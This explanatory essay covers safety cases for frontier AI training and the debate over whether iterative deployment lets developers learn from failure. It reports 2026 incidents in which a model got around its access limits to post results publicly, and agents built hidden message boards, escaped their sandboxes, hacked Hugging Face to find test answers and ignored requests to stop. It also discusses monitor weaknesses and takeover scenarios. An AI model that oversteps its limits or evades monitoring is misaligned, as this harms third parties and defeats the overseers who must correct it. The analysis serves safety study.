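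These methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Safety engineers start from the setting where a system will work, then identify what could go wrong there and what the system must never do. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether customers will use it to write poems or to run a chemical plant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a range of representative uses, including everyday ones, because a minor harm can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat it. Even then, it is unclear what a guard should measure in a conversation, which has no equivalent of a reactor's temperature to warn that something is about to go wrong.

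### Safety cases for training

Some of the danger may come before release, while a developer is still training a model that can use tools and write code. After several incidents with its own agents, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that companies be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

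The proposed documents cover three layers of protection: trying to train the model not to misbehave, confining it to sandboxes (isolated computer environments), and monitoring what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store records of the agents' actions where no one can alter them. They would also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looked might learn to conceal its intentions.

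Other rules are meant to prevent the complacency that worries Bloomfield and Rushby. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, a member of another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any of them could stop the run. If no one answered an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also need a plan for stopping every affected run if someone found a flaw in the argument.

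An automatic pause is a sensible default because waiting does little harm compared with a catastrophe. However, the reviewers would work for the company that wants to finish the run. In critical systems engineering, more dangerous systems generally require more independent checkers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors get enough access to check the case, but the company's own leaders hold the veto.

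The three layers could also fail together. A model that can escape its sandbox might also be able to deceive the monitors, so a developer can't estimate the chance that all three layers fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly attack its sandboxes, which may reveal shared weaknesses, but only those its current models can find.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. During training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. The model needs wider access once people use it for real work, so safety then depends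 more on the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI later suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. Under its proposal, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies should show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play.

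## Will developers of advanced AI be able to learn from failure?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems can't yet rule out catastrophic errors before release, so they also depend on what they learn from using the systems. In OpenAI's version, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, observes how it fails, and applies the lessons to the next one. Critics reply that nobody could apply the lessons if a system's first serious failure killed everyone. Much of the dispute is about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on that question.

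### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. In its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. Earlier systems would then offer little practice for handling AGI, so OpenAI treated them with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. For example, it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use.

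OpenAI now regards AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Real use reveals threats that developers didn't foresee, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued for a gradual transition, in which people could work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low.

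The 2025 statement also has caveats. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model became too risky for general release, the company might limit it to trusted users or release only a technology the model had developed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and suggests that experiments could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down.

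Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the 2025 statement put the burden of proof. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The burden of proof matters because the rule for when a model should answer a question also applies to when a developer should release a model. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a successful release would do good, the developer should release the model only when more than 99.9% confident that no catastrophe will follow.

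The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI argues that theory alone won't tell them how. But developers can run experiments without building ever more capable systems, so the need for evidence doesn't by itself justify continuing at the current pace.

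### Why Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects in *Irretrievability* that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if it turned against them, leaving developers no second attempt. Their method for preventing this therefore has to come from experiments on AI systems that couldn't have killed everyone.

Yudkowsky argues that the safety of test conditions is itself one way they differ from dangerous conditions. A treasurer who looks after ten dollars honestly might still steal a billion, and repeating the test with ten dollars would not reveal this. Similarly, an AI system that would seize power if it could might behave well for as long as it expects an attempt to fail.

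He compares the problem to projects that failed despite careful preparation. Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million, flew for 11 months before engineers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing, and an excellent knowledge of the physics. But its tests on Earth didn't exactly reproduce 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

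France had also learned from experience when it began the Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its borders, in 1929. The forts would have worked well in the First World War. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to send troops. In 1940 the Germans got through before France could respond, and France fell too quickly to correct its mistake.

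Yudkowsky argues that AI developers might recover from many small mistakes but have only one chance to handle superintelligence, just as a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times but has only one chance to survive as a business. He doesn't claim that experiments on weaker AI teach nothing, or that a disaster would have to be instantaneous. He applies the same argument to the proposal that several superintelligent systems could keep one another in check, because nobody could try again if the arrangement failed.

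These examples show that a well-prepared first attempt can fail, but they are all failures, so they don't show how often this happens. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, with Viking 1, succeeded. Yudkowsky relies more on a comparison between AI and spaceflight. He thinks that developers understand language models much less well than NASA understood its spacecraft, and that superintelligence will differ more from earlier AI than space differs from a vacuum chamber. A competent engineer would refuse a dangerous project they didn't understand well enough to expect it to work, and Yudkowsky thinks AI companies should do the same.

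### When would a failure be final?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what people mean by a critical attempt and points out that an attempt can be critical without being worrying. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by learning in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. Whether developers can do this with AI is a separate question from whether they would get a second chance.

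Carlsmith focuses on the moment when AI systems first become able to disempower humanity if they try. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Type of advantage | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and stop them from coordinating |
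| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short time | Limit how much power such agents could gain before people respond |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks developers should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over. If they succeeded, they would never face a critical attempt of the first type. But people may need AI systems to defend them against other AI systems. Human security staff might be unable to stop a superintelligent hacker, for example, and the AI agents guarding against it could become dangerous if they cooperated with it.

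When agents act separately, the danger depends on how quickly people regain control. Suppose escapes happen at random times, once a year on average. If people need two weeks to deal with each one, the chance of another in the meantime is about 4%. If they need six months, it is about 39%. Carlsmith warns that escapes might not be independent, because a war could give many agents an opportunity to escape at once, or one agent's attempt could encourage others.

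### Faults that nobody notices

Trial and error can fail even if developers have many attempts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if developers can see the problems with AI and keep fixing them, people will probably survive. He therefore wants researchers to focus on cases where this process fails.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems. He thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers has a similar effect. It may correct faults that people notice, but it also rewards the model for faults they overlook.

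GPT-4o's flattery partly supports this argument, although some users soon complained about it. A fault that raises ratings and draws no complaints would be more worrying.

Developers may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. The generator works, but nobody asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb until the plans are available everywhere. Leaded petrol was a real case where a short test would have been misleading. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's health took decades to become clear.

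Asking another AI system what to look for doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it helps people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. Testing the powder would mean following instructions from an adviser who may be hostile.

Wentworth also quotes Christiano's distinction between persuading someone and helping them. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which message makes Bob vote for Alice. It is much harder to learn whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because there may never be a clear result. As in the earlier supplier contract example, a system that learns from the easier measure can do gradual harm while every measured result improves.

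Wentworth's advice to concentrate on cases where iteration fails depends on a fairly sharp division between those cases and the ones where it works. If human feedback fixes most faults but hides a few, and developers only narrowly succeed, they might have failed without those fixes.

### How much has to carry over?

In 2022, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of confusing two claims. Christiano agreed that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but rejected the idea that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. *Irretrievability* makes it clear that Yudkowsky rejects that idea too.

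In the discussion beneath *Irretrievability*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Sam Marks describe the remaining disagreement as one of degree. Marks thinks every new level of capability brings some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can reduce this risk substantially. How much it helps depends on how long developers have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. A defender of Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to painters, who already know that selling paintings brings in money when they ask whether they will sell enough to pay the rent.

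Suppose developers face four critical attempts, as successive generations of AI become able to take over, and that each attempt would have a 60% chance of failure if developers had learned nothing in advance. These figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Share of the risk that earlier work removes | Chance of failure per attempt | Chance that all four succeed |
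|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 24% |
| 90% | 6% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 98% |

Two people who agree on everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people will probably survive, if one expects earlier work to remove 90% of the risk and the other expects 50%. Even if that work removes 99%, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, which most people would consider unacceptable in an aircraft.

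Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs exercises that simulate how AI development might unfold, expects AI developers to get more than one critical attempt. He treats being "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical space capsules have carried astronauts safely, the eleventh flight is barely a first attempt. But engineers can test a rocket with a dummy in place of an astronaut because the rocket flies the same way with either, as long as they weigh the same. An AI system might try to work out whether it is being tested, so good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of safety. Companies are also racing one another and have strong incentives to believe that their own systems are safe.

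Kokotajlo roughly estimates an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies continue with their current plans. He says the odds would improve with very realistic tests, which would make an attempt less new, and layers of monitoring, which would make a failure less likely to be fatal. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a fairly capable AI system that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improve it until it does so in every situation, but calls building a superintelligence on this basis reckless and likely to fail.

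OpenAI's policy will work only if dangerous tendencies appear while the harm they can do is still limited, and if developers notice and repair them before building something much more capable. The repairs also have to work on the new system. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on some AI system, or group of systems, becoming able to defeat humanity and differing too much from anything tested before. Wentworth's warning applies even without a sudden change, if some serious faults stay hidden.

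### A model that posted its results in public

OpenAI sees its experience with a model that works alone for long periods as evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several failures that earlier tests had missed and that the company found only after giving the model to a limited group of employees. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour getting around the limits on its access and then posted the results on a public website, as the public benchmark's instructions required.

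OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

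The company also found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents made it behave more safely in use. This suggests that lessons from tests can carry over to ordinary work, but it doesn't suggest that they will carry over to much more capable models.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries on the benchmark cite it. The method's spread was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a dangerous discovery either.

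### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet, and attacked outside systems, mainly to find answers to the tests.

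The table covers this incident and a later one, in which a research model again gained internet access.

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised message board | From 12 May | Late May, by one OpenAI team | 5 August | Staff accidentally erased it in early July, and agents rebuilt it by 8 July |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI began containment on 20 July |
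| Internet access by a research model | September | September | Late September | OpenAI contained it and paused training until 1 October |

The team that noticed the message board in May had also seen agents use the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff fixed some of the weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or its significance, even though another part of the company had the information they needed to correct the fault. The tests resumed, and agents soon made another message board.

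When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been a victim too, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI took another four days to learn that its own agents were responsible.

Early accounts of the incident suggested that one or two agents were involved, but METR attributed the attack to about 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

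METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The account of the missed warnings in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to how it had trained and tested the agents. The 898 test tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed but continued for days because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it.

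The training records also contained warnings. During one training run, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI discovered this trend only after the breach, when it searched the records with better monitoring tools. This resembles Wentworth's hidden faults, except that OpenAI already had the evidence and could have found it earlier.

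The incident also shows why Carlsmith's proposal to prevent coordination may be difficult to carry out. OpenAI hadn't given most of these agents a way to communicate, but they found one and divided up the work. They were far from unified, and some interfered with others or ignored requests to stop. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the agents were pursuing test scores and goals they picked up from one another, rather than planning to take over.

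### Pauses and further failures

OpenAI contained the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many other tasks remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company also extended its monitoring to more of its models' work, which added about 20% to the computing costs of the monitored activity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

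These measures didn't prevent another failure. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, it barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired.

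Inc. Russia links the same pause to incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents republished public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked. OpenAI said it might have to pause again as new problems appeared. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

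The September failure had a different immediate cause from the July one, and OpenAI contained it, so it doesn't prove that the July repairs were useless. But closing the routes agents used in July hadn't solved the general problem, because agents had again reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. The large number of affected organisations may partly reflect a more thorough search of old records, so it doesn't show that failures were becoming more common.

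Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

OpenAI has let outsiders check some of its safeguards. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to work inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified this. The public saw only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced further work of this kind with METR, Apollo Research,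 Goodfire and Transluce.

### How fast would a correction have to be?

OpenAI started to contain its agents 69 days after the first entry on the message board and nine days after the breach of Hugging Face began. Containment took about a day once OpenAI's security system raised the alarm on 19 July. Most of the delay was therefore in recognising the problem, although lasting repairs took much longer.

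OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Willison notes that the agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. An hour's delay would have left time to interrupt that attack if the monitor had detected its first signs.

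An hour can still be a long time for a large group of agents. The agents in the attack exchanged 70,000 messages and files over six days, an average of about 490 an hour. A group that worked 100 times faster would exchange that many in 36 seconds. Agents can therefore make more decisions during a delay even as the delay gets shorter.

A repair also has to reach the systems that need it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security risk. But they hadn't released a new version at the time, so the flaw remained in programs that used the old one.

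### Why both sides cite the same incidents

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that dangerous behaviour appeared while its effects were limited. This behaviour led OpenAI to delay valuable training runs, expand its monitoring, and bring in outside reviewers. Without the tests, the company might have discovered the same tendencies later, in a more capable model. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

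Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that a company with strong reasons to prevent the breach missed warnings for weeks. The company had time to learn because its agents couldn't do irreparable harm on a global scale. If the agents had been able to disable their monitors and keep control of the systems they entered, the same delay might have been fatal. The agents' success at evading restrictions is also a reason to doubt that future systems will remain confined while developers study them.

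The incidents are evidence against a version of OpenAI's case that assumes quick detection, and against any claim that dangerous behaviour always stays hidden until it is too late. They provide much less evidence about whether repairs made now will work on systems able to disempower humanity, because none of them involved such a system.

Developers could collect better evidence by recording which failures they expect, and how well their safeguards should contain them, before giving each new model more access. Outside assessors could then count the serious surprises. If such surprises became rare over several generations of models, that would support the view that lessons carry over, though Yudkowsky could still object that the step to a system able to defeat humanity might be different. If they remained common, developers would have a strong reason to stop before taking that step.
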